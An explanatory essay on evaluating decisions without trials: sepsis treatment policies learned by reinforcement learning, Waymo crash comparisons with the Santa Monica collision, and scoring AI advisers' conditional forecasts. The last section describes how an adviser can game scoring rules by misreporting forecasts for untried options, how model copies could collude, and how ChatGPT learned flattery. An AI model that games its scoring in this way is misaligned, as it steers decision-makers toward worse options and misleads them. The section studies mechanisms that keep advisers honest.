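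In principle, the weights should correct for this, because an untreated severely ill patient would count for many others. An invented example shows why the correction can fail. Of 1,000 patients, 900 are mildly ill, and 5% of them die with or without treatment. The other 100 are severely ill, and 40% of them die with treatment and 80% without. Doctors treat half of the mild cases and 99% of the severe ones, so about 8.5% of all patients die. If nobody received treatment, 12.5% would die.

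There is a 37% chance that the records contain no severely ill patient who went untreated. In that case, weighted importance sampling estimates a 5% death rate without treatment, which makes withholding treatment look better than what doctors do. If the records contain one such patient, who dies, that patient has a weight of 100 and the estimate rises to 14.5%, so the policy's apparent merit depends on one person.

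Gottesman and colleagues also found that their learning algorithm recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained almost no data on leaving such patients untreated, so the algorithm could rate this rarely used option as better.

Jeter and colleagues made a similar criticism of the AI Clinician in 2019. They observed that giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most runs of the analysis, and argued that the AI scored high for the same reason. They also questioned whether the table of transitions fitted real patients, and described a patient with low blood pressure for whom they considered the recommended doses unsuitable.

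Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the estimate for the no-drug policy was misleading because it used only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI's policy could not have the same problem because it gave more vasopressor than doctors did. They also said that their critics had built a different model from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, so its behaviour with one patient showed nothing about the AI Clinician. They stressed that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

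The AI Clinician's creators were right about the attempted reproduction, but their answer on bias is less convincing. A policy's score can come from unusual patients even if the policy doesn't withhold drugs. In Gottesman and colleagues' study, the 25 usable patients stayed for an average of about 15 hours (3.7 steps), compared with 52 hours (13 steps) for patients in general. Three of the AI Clinician's creators, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had co-written that study.

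To show that their system made familiar recommendations, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. In the other 237, 5% or fewer had. A 5% share may be enough to learn about one decision, but if doctors chose the recommended action 5% of the time at each of five steps, only one patient in 3.2 million would receive all five.

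To check the transition table, the researchers simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. This is good evidence that the model reproduces what happens under ordinary treatment, but the simulation did not test its predictions for the different actions the AI's policy chooses.

The original paper's second argument for the AI Clinician was that patients died least often when their doses were closest to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses, and most of the dose ranges were so low that any policy usually recommended doses close to zero. A large gap between the actual and recommended dose therefore often meant only that the patient was very ill. The AI Clinician used the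 same kind of dose ranges, so its pattern could have the same explanation.

The recommendations can also depend on arbitrary choices in building the model. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 states, then repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement with the original fell to 14%. When recommendations for a patient conflict, at most one can be the best, and the records may not show which.

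### Causes missing from the records

Like other adjustments of hospital records, these calculations assume that no confounder is missing from the records. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019) use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how wrong this assumption can be before a conclusion fails.

The number Γ (gamma) describes the strength of a hidden cause, which is something the doctor can see but the records omit. If two patients have identical records, a hidden cause may make their odds of getting a treatment differ by a factor of up to Γ. If Γ is 1, the records omit nothing that affects who gets the treatment. If Γ is 2, one patient might have a 50% chance of getting it and the other 67%.

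A hidden cause that modestly affects every treatment decision can severely distort the estimate of a treatment's value. Suppose half of all patients will recover and half will die, whatever anyone does, and the doctor has some sense of which are which. At each step, the odds of treatment are twice as high for patients who will recover. In Namkoong and colleagues' symmetrical version of this example, patients who will recover are 2⁵, or 32, times as likely as the others to be treated at all ten steps. The records would show 97% of always-treated patients recovering and only 3% of never-treated patients, although the treatment does nothing, and even infinitely many records would not correct the error.

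The value of treatments is easier to estimate if a hidden cause affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues consider whether to start antibiotics when a sepsis patient arrives. They suggest that an unrecorded illness, such as undiagnosed heart failure, might influence that choice, while later decisions follow protocols based on recorded measurements. They tested their method on a simulator, where they knew the right answer and could set the strength of the hidden cause.

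For each assumed value of Γ, the method finds the best and worst results a policy could have that are consistent with the records. When the researchers set the true Γ to 5, the worst result for starting antibiotics immediately was better than the best result for not doing so as long as the assumed Γ was below 5.6. A Γ of 5.6 allows two patients with identical records to have an 85% and a 50% chance of getting antibiotics. A simpler method, which multiplied or divided each record's contribution by Γ, supported the same conclusion only up to a Γ of 1.75.

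These results show that the method can work, but they don't measure how much antibiotics help real patients. The simulation ran for at most five steps, and Namkoong and colleagues found that overlap became a problem beyond about ten steps. The assumption that only one decision is confounded would be hard to defend for the AI Clinician, because doctors reassess the patient each time they adjust a dose.

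### When to start vasopressin

A more recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025), simplified the problem by considering one drug and one decision. Doctors usually begin treating septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, with the vasopressor norepinephrine. They may later add vasopressin, but nobody knows exactly when they should. The researchers trained a reinforcement learning system on data from 3,608 patients in California to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then evaluated the resulting rule on other patients, including 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere.

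In those hospitals, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. The median norepinephrine dose at that point would have been 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute under the rule, compared with 0.37 under the doctors. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, guidelines suggest adding vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.25 to 0.50, so the rule's timing is less unusual than the share of patients it would treat.

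The rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher under weighted importance sampling (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis, patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital than those whose treatment differed from it (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). This odds ratio does not quite estimate the effect of hospitals adopting the rule, because some of their patients already receive the treatment it recommends.

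Overlap is limited here too. Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule recommended it, but started it in the recommended hour for only 338 of them (14%). An hour's difference may not matter much, but the records contain few examples of doctors following the rule exactly.

The researchers checked for hidden confounding with an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole result. Because deaths were common, the odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly 0.9. With r = 1/0.9, or 1.11, the E-value is

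r + √(r × (r − 1)) = 1.46

An unrecorded factor that made patients 46% more likely to receive treatment matching the rule, and 46% more likely to survive, could account for the apparent benefit. If both figures were about 27%, that would be enough for the confidence interval to include no effect. The records didn't include the source of infection or when doctors brought it under control, and both could plausibly have effects that large. Kalimouttou and colleagues also acknowledge that early vasopressin may indicate a more attentive team.

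Two of the researchers' other checks were reassuring. The rule showed no clear link with whether patients died in odd-numbered or even-numbered hours, an outcome it shouldn't affect. An arbitrary policy of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began also did not appear to reduce deaths. But the main result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, gave the parts of the reward equal weight, or discounted future rewards more steeply.

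Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, raise further doubts about the reward. The system lost 20 points for a death but could gain a point each time the norepinephrine dose fell, so twenty reductions would offset a death. However, the system's rule also scored better than doctors on the mortality part of the reward alone. Murray and colleagues also criticize the simple rules that Kalimouttou and colleagues used for comparison, such as waiting until norepinephrine exceeded 0.7. These rules start vasopressin later than current guidelines suggest, so beating them doesn't show that doctors need a machine learning system rather than a better simple rule.

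Murray and colleagues consider the estimated benefit larger than earlier evidence would suggest, citing a meta-analysis of randomized trials in which drugs of this type had a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). The study's odds ratio of 0.81 is roughly a risk ratio of 0.9, which lies within that interval, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The trials also mostly tested whether to give the drug, while the rule concerns when to start it. A modest benefit from earlier vasopressin is plausible, but the trials don't confirm it.

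Other specialists are cautious. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* discusses a different observational study from 2025 and concludes that the severity of shock matters more than arbitrary time limits.

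### From records to a trial

Kalimouttou and colleagues say that doctors should not use the rule at the bedside until randomized trials have tested it. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that researchers plan to introduce the rule in clinical settings. In October 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether sepsis treatment systems would improve decisions in practice. Their experiment used written cases, so it couldn't measure survival.

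A trial of the vasopressin rule looks feasible. If the rule lowered mortality from 40% to 36%, the trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group, and more if doctors often ignored the advice. Researchers could also randomize when to start vasopressin within the range that doctors already consider reasonable, for example at a norepinephrine dose of either 0.2 or 0.4. They would then know the probability of each choice, no hidden cause could influence which one was made, and the records would contain many examples of both. Later researchers could use those records to evaluate other rules that choose between the two doses.

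If no doctor has tried a treatment, there are no records from which to estimate its value, so a trial would have to come first.

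## Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Waymo runs taxis without drivers in several American cities. Because nobody assigns trips at random to its cars or to human drivers, researchers compare the cars' crashes per mile with a benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers in similar conditions. On average, Waymo's cars crash much less often. This comparison doesn't show what a human driver would have done in any one crash, so Waymo tries to estimate that with simulation.

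### Matching the benchmark

By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than expected from a benchmark for average human drivers over the same distance (0.67 per million miles against 3.77). They also had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, about three compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark.

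The benchmark comes from police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Crash rates vary within a city, so Waymo weights each area by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average rate is 2.8. If Waymo's cars do 70% of their driving downtown, the right comparison is 4.8, the rate human drivers would have if they drove where Waymo does. Adjusting hospital death rates for severity of illness works the same way.

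Waymo also has to correct for unreported crashes. Companies that run driverless cars have had to report even trivial bumps to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, while human drivers often report nothing. The agency estimates that the police never learn of 32% of injury crashes. Dividing the human injury rate by 0.68 to allow for this raises it by almost half. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

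Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo's taxis do an unusually large share of their driving then, the comparison understates their advantage.

### A second estimate

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate estimate for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers. They still had to rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. To account for unreported crashes, they removed from Waymo's total the crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported, rather than adding missing crashes to the human total.

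Researchers read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated cars between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes (22%), 64 of which involved a Waymo car with no driver. Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million miles, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. That rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60 to 75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

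The two estimates agree fairly well in some cities and badly in others.

| | Injury crashes, Waymo's estimate (to June 2026) | All police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues (2021–2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 84% lower | 3% higher |
| All cities studied | 82% lower | 68% lower |

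The second figure for Austin comes from only two Waymo crashes, so San Francisco better shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. Teoh and colleagues also counted crashes that damaged only property, and their figures for injury crashes alone imply a 76% reduction there. Their benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mostly in San Francisco itself. Human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in that wider area, while Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap, and most of the rest is probably due to differences between the two areas. Waymo's latest injury rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than the city benchmark, but would be 47% lower than the rate for the wider area. The city benchmark better matches where the cars drove.

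The results also depend on the type of crash. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark (15 crashes compared with a benchmark of 404), but front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it (88 compared with 169). Waymo's peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) found the same 96% reduction at intersections over 56.7 million miles. A good driver can avoid hitting the car in front more easily than being hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo's cars were also hit from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

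For rarer types of crash, it can be unclear whether driverless cars have more or fewer than human drivers. Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists. Teoh and colleagues estimate 19% more crashes with cyclists, but their estimate is based on three crashes, and the confidence interval runs from 62% fewer to nearly four times as many.

### What could still bias the comparison

Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so Waymo's injury rate would be lower than human drivers' even if its cars crashed just as often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found injuries in 28% of 167 driverless crashes, 44% of those with passengers in the driverless car, and 66% of comparable human crashes. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity, though trips with passengers may also differ from empty trips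 in route and time of day.

Empty cars put fewer people in harm's way, but they also add traffic. Suppose a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger. If it has 68% fewer crashes per mile driven than people driving themselves, it has only 36% fewer per mile with a passenger.

Other differences are harder to measure. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, but nobody knows how much of each group's driving was on such roads. If Waymo's cars did a larger share of their driving there, some of their advantage in serious crashes could come from the slower roads. Waymo can also take its cars off the road in difficult conditions while human drivers carry on. It suspended service in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025 after its cars blocked streets, according to KQED's *Waymo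 Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

The companies also write the crash descriptions. In Jang's study, a language model that read these descriptions recognized only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated car had hit the other party, according to the recorded point of contact. Findings about who hit whom are therefore less certain if they depend on the descriptions, as Teoh and colleagues' do.

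Even so, these problems would have to be severe to account for the whole difference. The vasopressin rule had an E-value of 1.46. By the same calculation, a rate ratio of 0.32 has an E-value of 5.7, so an unrecorded condition would have to be linked that strongly to both who was driving and the risk of a crash. Location can have a very large effect, but Waymo's cars work mostly in dense areas, where human drivers crash more, so a poor match on location would probably make Waymo's record look worse.

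The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's cars were in no fatal crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study, but at the human rate we would expect only about one in 50 million miles. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, there would still be a 33% chance of seeing none.

A low crash rate can also hide a specific weakness, because a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026.

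These results also don't apply to other companies, which don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the federal data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

Both estimates compare Waymo's cars with all human drivers, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That comparison makes sense for estimating what would happen if Waymo's cars replaced today's drivers, but it doesn't show whether the cars drive as well as a careful person. A crash rate for careful driving is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

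### The crash in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, released preliminary findings in March. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned onto another street, where it was travelling at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road in front of it, emerging from behind a large SUV.

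The car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and didn't need to go to hospital by ambulance.

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl, and that its peer-reviewed model predicts a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so the difference could matter a great deal to a child.

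### How Waymo simulates an attentive driver

Waymo calls its model driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company uses it.

The first step is to estimate how quickly a person would respond. Researchers mark the moment when a driver could first see that something surprising was happening, and the moment when the danger would have become clear. The time between the two is called the ramp-up time, and people respond more slowly when it is longer. For 36 real rear-end crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's researchers found that, in seconds,

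response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

By this formula, a driver responds to a sudden danger after about 0.63 seconds, and to a danger that takes a second to become clear after 1.1 seconds. In its tests, Waymo assumes the model driver responds faster to pedestrians and cyclists than to other vehicles, which makes the model driver harder to outperform.

The simulation then tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever works best. A real driver would have to choose one without knowing the results. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver consistently performs at NIEON's level, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

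*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares Waymo's software with the model driver in 16 dangerous situations reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided 12 of the collisions and removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 10 and 84% for the model driver. Both did far better than the drivers in the original crashes, but 16 cases are only modest evidence that the software is better than an attentive human.

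NIEON models only how a driver responds to danger. Scanlon and colleagues explain that the simulated human starts from whatever the automated car was doing before the danger arose. In the Santa Monica case, the simulated attentive driver was therefore in the same place, also travelling at 17 mph, when the girl appeared.

### How speed and reaction time affect the impact

A simplified calculation shows why that starting point matters. Assume that the driver brakes in a straight line, that hard braking slows the car by 24 feet per second every second, and that the girl comes into view when the car is 20 feet from the point of impact. The 20-foot figure was invented to give results close to Waymo's.

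If v is the car's initial speed in feet per second and t is the driver's reaction time in seconds, the car travels vt feet before it starts to slow down. It then has 20 − vt feet left for braking, so

impact speed = √(v² − 2 × 24 × (20 − vt))

If vt is 20 or more, the car hits the girl at its initial speed. If the number under the square root is zero or negative, the car stops in time.

At 17 mph, a car covers 24.9 feet per second. A driver who reacts in 0.65 seconds travels 16.2 feet before braking, has 3.8 feet left to slow down, and hits the girl at 14 mph. A driver who reacts in 0.35 seconds has 11.3 feet left and hits her at 6 mph. On these assumptions about braking, the gap between Waymo's two figures comes from a difference of about 0.3 seconds in reaction time.

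| Speed when the girl appears | Impact after a 0.35-second reaction | After 0.65 seconds | After 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 22 mph | 25 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph | 17 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph | 15 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time | 10 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A driver going 10 mph who takes one second to react avoids the girl, while a driver going 17 mph with the quickest reaction in the table still hits her.

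The results are sensitive to the distance at which the girl came into view, so a serious reconstruction needs the car's recordings. If that distance had been 25 feet, the quickest driver at 17 mph would have stopped in time, and the one with a 0.65-second reaction would have hit her at about 10 mph.

### When the alternative begins

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, thinks Waymo chose the wrong comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risk before the child came into view. The reasons to do so included the other children, crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles mentioned in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). Koopman adds in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver might have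 taken a different route.

Others compare the car with a less careful driver. Riggs, a University of San Francisco researcher, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many drivers in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed.

These claims are compatible. On the assumptions above, an attentive driver at 17 mph would have hit the girl harder than Waymo's car did, one at 25 mph would have hit her much harder, and one who had slowed to 12 mph would have stopped in time. Waymo's comparison tests how well the car responded once it could see her, while Koopman's tests whether it should have been going that fast. To estimate how the girl would have fared without driverless cars, researchers would need to know the range of speeds people drive past that school. Courts make a similar choice of alternative when they decide legal causation.

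The speed limit doesn't show what a careful driver would have done. The crash happened in a 25-mph school zone, where 17 mph was legal, but only about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. A car travelling at 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB's preliminary findings don't give the car's speed inside the slower zone. In the table, a driver with a 0.65-second reaction time who had stayed at 15 mph would have hit the girl at 10 mph instead of 14 mph.

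If the alternative starts earlier, the car also reaches the girl at a different time. She came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed its path. A car arriving half a second later might have missed her even at 17 mph. A driver who had slowed down for the school might therefore have avoided her partly by luck, as might a driver who had lost half a second while adjusting the radio. A better test of caution would simulate many mornings, with children stepping out at different moments, and count how often each driver hit someone and how hard.

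NHTSA opened an investigation on January 28 into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. It plans to look at how the cars are meant to behave near schools, whether they obey speed limits, and what this car did after the impact. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

NTSB investigators have more evidence than the public does, including video from the car and from a school security camera. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video to show, for example, what the girl was doing before she emerged. Peer review of the model doesn't let outsiders check the 14 mph figure, because the figure also depends on the data Waymo entered for this crash.

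### Why simulation works better for cars than for patients

A simulation can credibly estimate the effect of a different action in the second or two before a crash. The car's sensors record where everyone was and how fast they were moving. The laws of motion then determine how far the car would travel under any braking or steering, including a manoeuvre nobody has tried. Waymo can also check its simulations against real runs on a test track, as Kusano and colleagues describe.

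The AI Clinician study had neither advantage, because no known equations could predict how a patient would respond to a different series of doses, and the hospital records left out some of what doctors saw.

Evaluators could even use this kind of simulation to judge a superhuman driver. If a car swerved in a way that every driving instructor considered reckless, a simulation could show whether braking would have caused a collision that the swerve avoided, even if nobody understood why the car swerved.

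The simulated human's behaviour is less certain than the simulated car's, because response times vary between people and, as Kusano and colleagues say, parts of the model depend on expert judgement. Their tests also don't estimate whether an emergency stop or swerve would lead to a second collision with someone else, because that would require predicting what other people do. An alternative that begins earlier needs more of these predictions, so simulation is better at answering Waymo's question about the last second than Koopman's question about the approach to the school.

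Few other high-stakes decisions are recorded in detail and have effects governed by known physics. The effects of an interest rate or a prison sentence depend on how people react over months or years, and no sensor records everything that might influence those reactions. The closest parallels are in engineering. After a blackout, for instance, engineers can use recorded power flows to calculate whether disconnecting one line sooner would have kept the next from overloading.

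## Scoring an adviser on its forecasts for each option

No equations predict how an economy will respond to a new interest rate, but an AI system might forecast it well. A decision-maker could ask the system what will happen under each option, choose the option with the best predicted outcome, and later score that prediction against what happened. Nobody would have to understand the system's reasons, so in principle this would work for superhuman advice. But this method never tests the forecasts for the other options, and an adviser can sometimes raise its score by getting those wrong.

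### Rewarding honest probabilities

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The logarithmic score is log p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who forecasts a 70% chance of rain scores log 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if it rains and log 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it doesn't. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0.

If the forecaster believes the chance is 70% but reports r, the expected score is

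0.7 × log r + 0.3 × log(1 − r)

If an adviser believes an outcome is 70% likely, its expected logarithmic score is −0.61 for reporting 70%, −0.76 for reporting 90% and −0.69 for reporting 50%. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that developers already use the logarithmic score, with its sign reversed, to train language models.

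Proper scoring rules assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be exactly right, because readers' reactions would make a run that likely. But with their figures, the best expected score comes from a forecast of about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely. An alarming forecast scores well here because it makes the outcome more predictable than a reassuring one does.

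Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if someone takes a particular action, seem to avoid this. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing only if it expects many Covid-19 cases. If distancing always prevents an outbreak, and an outbreak always happens without it, every unconditional forecast is wrong. But the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does.

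### The option nobody tries

In 2010, Othman and Sandholm identified a flaw specific to conditional forecasts. Hudson (2024) retells their example in *Joint Scoring Rules*. The adviser knows that option 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and option 2 with probability 0.25, and the decision-maker takes whichever option has the higher forecast.

| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for option 1 | 50% | 20% |
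| Forecast for option 2 | 25% | 25% |
| Decision-maker takes | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| True chance of success | 50% | 25% |
| Adviser's expected score | −0.69 | −0.56 |

Option 2 fails three times in four, so its result is easier to predict. By understating option 1's chance of success, the adviser gets a better score but halves the decision-maker's chance of success. Nobody tries option 1, so no outcome contradicts the 20% forecast. Checking the adviser's past forecasts wouldn't reveal the problem either, because options with a forecast of 25% would succeed a quarter of the time.

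Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring formula fixes this if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast and the formula applies the same rule to every outcome, good or bad.

An AI system could make such reports without intending to mislead. If a company tries several models and keeps the one with the most accurate forecasts, it may end up with one that steers people towards predictable options. Training on past events is safer, because forecasts can't change the past, but Hudson warns that a model trained this way might still behave differently once its forecasts influence what people do.

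### Giving every option a chance

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) solves the problem by having the decision-maker sometimes take an option that looks worse. Every option has some chance of being chosen, and the decision-maker divides the adviser's score by the chance of the option that was chosen. If option 2 has a 10% chance, its forecast is tested only one time in ten, but the score then counts ten times as much.

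On average these two effects cancel, so the adviser's expected score is the same as if both forecasts were always scored. In the example, honest reporting now has an expected score of −1.26, while reporting 20% for option 1 has an expected score of −1.48, so the false report no longer improves the adviser's score. Analysts who reweight hospital records similarly divide by the probability of the doctor's choice.

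Chen and colleagues also prove that a scheme can strictly reward honesty about every option only if every option has some chance of being tried. A manager who wanted to hire the faster of two developers would therefore have to risk hiring the slower one, and the researchers concede that a promise to do so isn't credible. Making the chance tiny doesn't solve the problem, because a one-in-a-thousand chance requires multiplying the score by a thousand, and the possible payments grow without limit as the chance shrinks. When the score trains an AI instead of paying a person, tiny chances require enormous amounts of training data. If an option might be catastrophic, nobody should try it just to keep an adviser honest.

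### Paying for results

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer let the decision-maker always take the recommended option, but the adviser's pay depends on how well things turn out. For example, an adviser who owns 1% of a company gains most by recommending whatever is best for the company.

The decision-maker can also find out how good the adviser thinks the option is by selling the adviser shares at rising prices. Suppose there are 100 shares, each of which pays $1 if the project succeeds, and they cost 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to $1. An adviser who recommends option 1 and thinks it has a 50% chance of success buys 50 shares, which cost $12.75 and pay $25 on average. If the adviser instead recommended option 2, which it thinks has a 25% chance, it would buy 25 shares, which cost $3.25 and pay $6.25 on average. The adviser therefore expects to make $12.25 by recommending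 option 1 and only $3 by recommending option 2, and the number of shares it buys shows its estimate.

The decision-maker can't learn much more this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the scheme can't also reward accuracy about, say, a particular side effect, because the adviser would then favour treatments with predictable side effects. Boeken and colleagues found an exception for cases where the decision-maker knows that the options differ in value by at least some minimum amount. A bonus for accuracy smaller than this gap can't make a worse option more profitable to recommend. When there are several advisers, none can be allowed to profit from a project's failure, so a sceptic can't make money by betting against it.

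Rewarding an adviser for results also requires measuring what the decision-maker wants. If the measure is poor, such as thumbs-up clicks, the adviser may learn to flatter, as ChatGPT did. Some safety researchers want powerful AI systems to only make predictions, so that they don't pursue goals of their own. Rewarding such a system for results would give up much of that advantage.

### Making advisers compete

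Hudson keeps accuracy as the goal but scores each adviser against the others:

adviser's score = score of own forecast − average score of the other advisers' forecasts

Only forecasts for the option taken are scored. With two advisers, the competition is zero-sum. If both know the same things, neither gains by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable option, because doing so would raise both scores equally. When their forecasts for an option differ, the decision-maker acts on the more optimistic one.

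For example, suppose both advisers report 20% for option 1. The decision-maker takes option 2, and both score 0. If one adviser switches to the true 50%, the decision-maker takes option 1, and that adviser can expect to beat the other by 0.22. Exaggeration also fails, because if both claim that option 2 has a 90% chance, either can gain by switching to the true 25%. The decision stays the same, since the other's forecast still makes option 2 look best, and the one who switches can expect to win by 1.19.

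In an equilibrium, no adviser can gain by changing only their own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker chooses the best option and the advisers forecast its results honestly. Forecasts for the other options can still be somewhat wrong. When the list of options is long, the decision-maker can split it in half, ask for forecasts for each half, and repeat this with the better half, so a thousand options take about ten rounds.

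The proof assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that one of them wrongly thinks option 2 has a 60% chance of success. The decision-maker acts on this optimistic forecast and takes the worse option, even if the other adviser reports the truth.

Averaging the forecasts would avoid that mistake if both advisers reported what they believed, because option 1 would average 50% and option 2 would average 42.5%. But averaging brings back Othman and Sandholm's problem, because the better-informed adviser can gain by reporting 30% for option 1, which lowers that option's average to 40%. The decision-maker then takes option 2, where the better-informed adviser can expect to win by 0.25 because of the rival's mistake, and nobody tests the false 30%.

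Two copies of one AI model would have more equal knowledge, but they would also share mistakes and might find it easy to collude. Colluding can't raise both scores, since the scores always add up to zero. But if the model had some other aim, both copies could give the same false forecasts and still score 0, as they would if both were honest.

### When even the tested forecast is false

In Othman and Sandholm's example, the forecast for the option taken is at least true. Boeken and colleagues show that even that forecast can be false when people don't simply take the option with the best forecast.

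Suppose a hospital uses a cheap treatment if its forecast success rate is at least 30%, and an expensive one otherwise. The true success rates are 25% for the cheap treatment and 50% for the expensive one. An honest adviser expects a score of −0.69, because the hospital uses the expensive treatment. An adviser who reports 30% for the cheap treatment expects −0.57, even though that forecast is false and the hospital will use the cheap treatment and observe the result.

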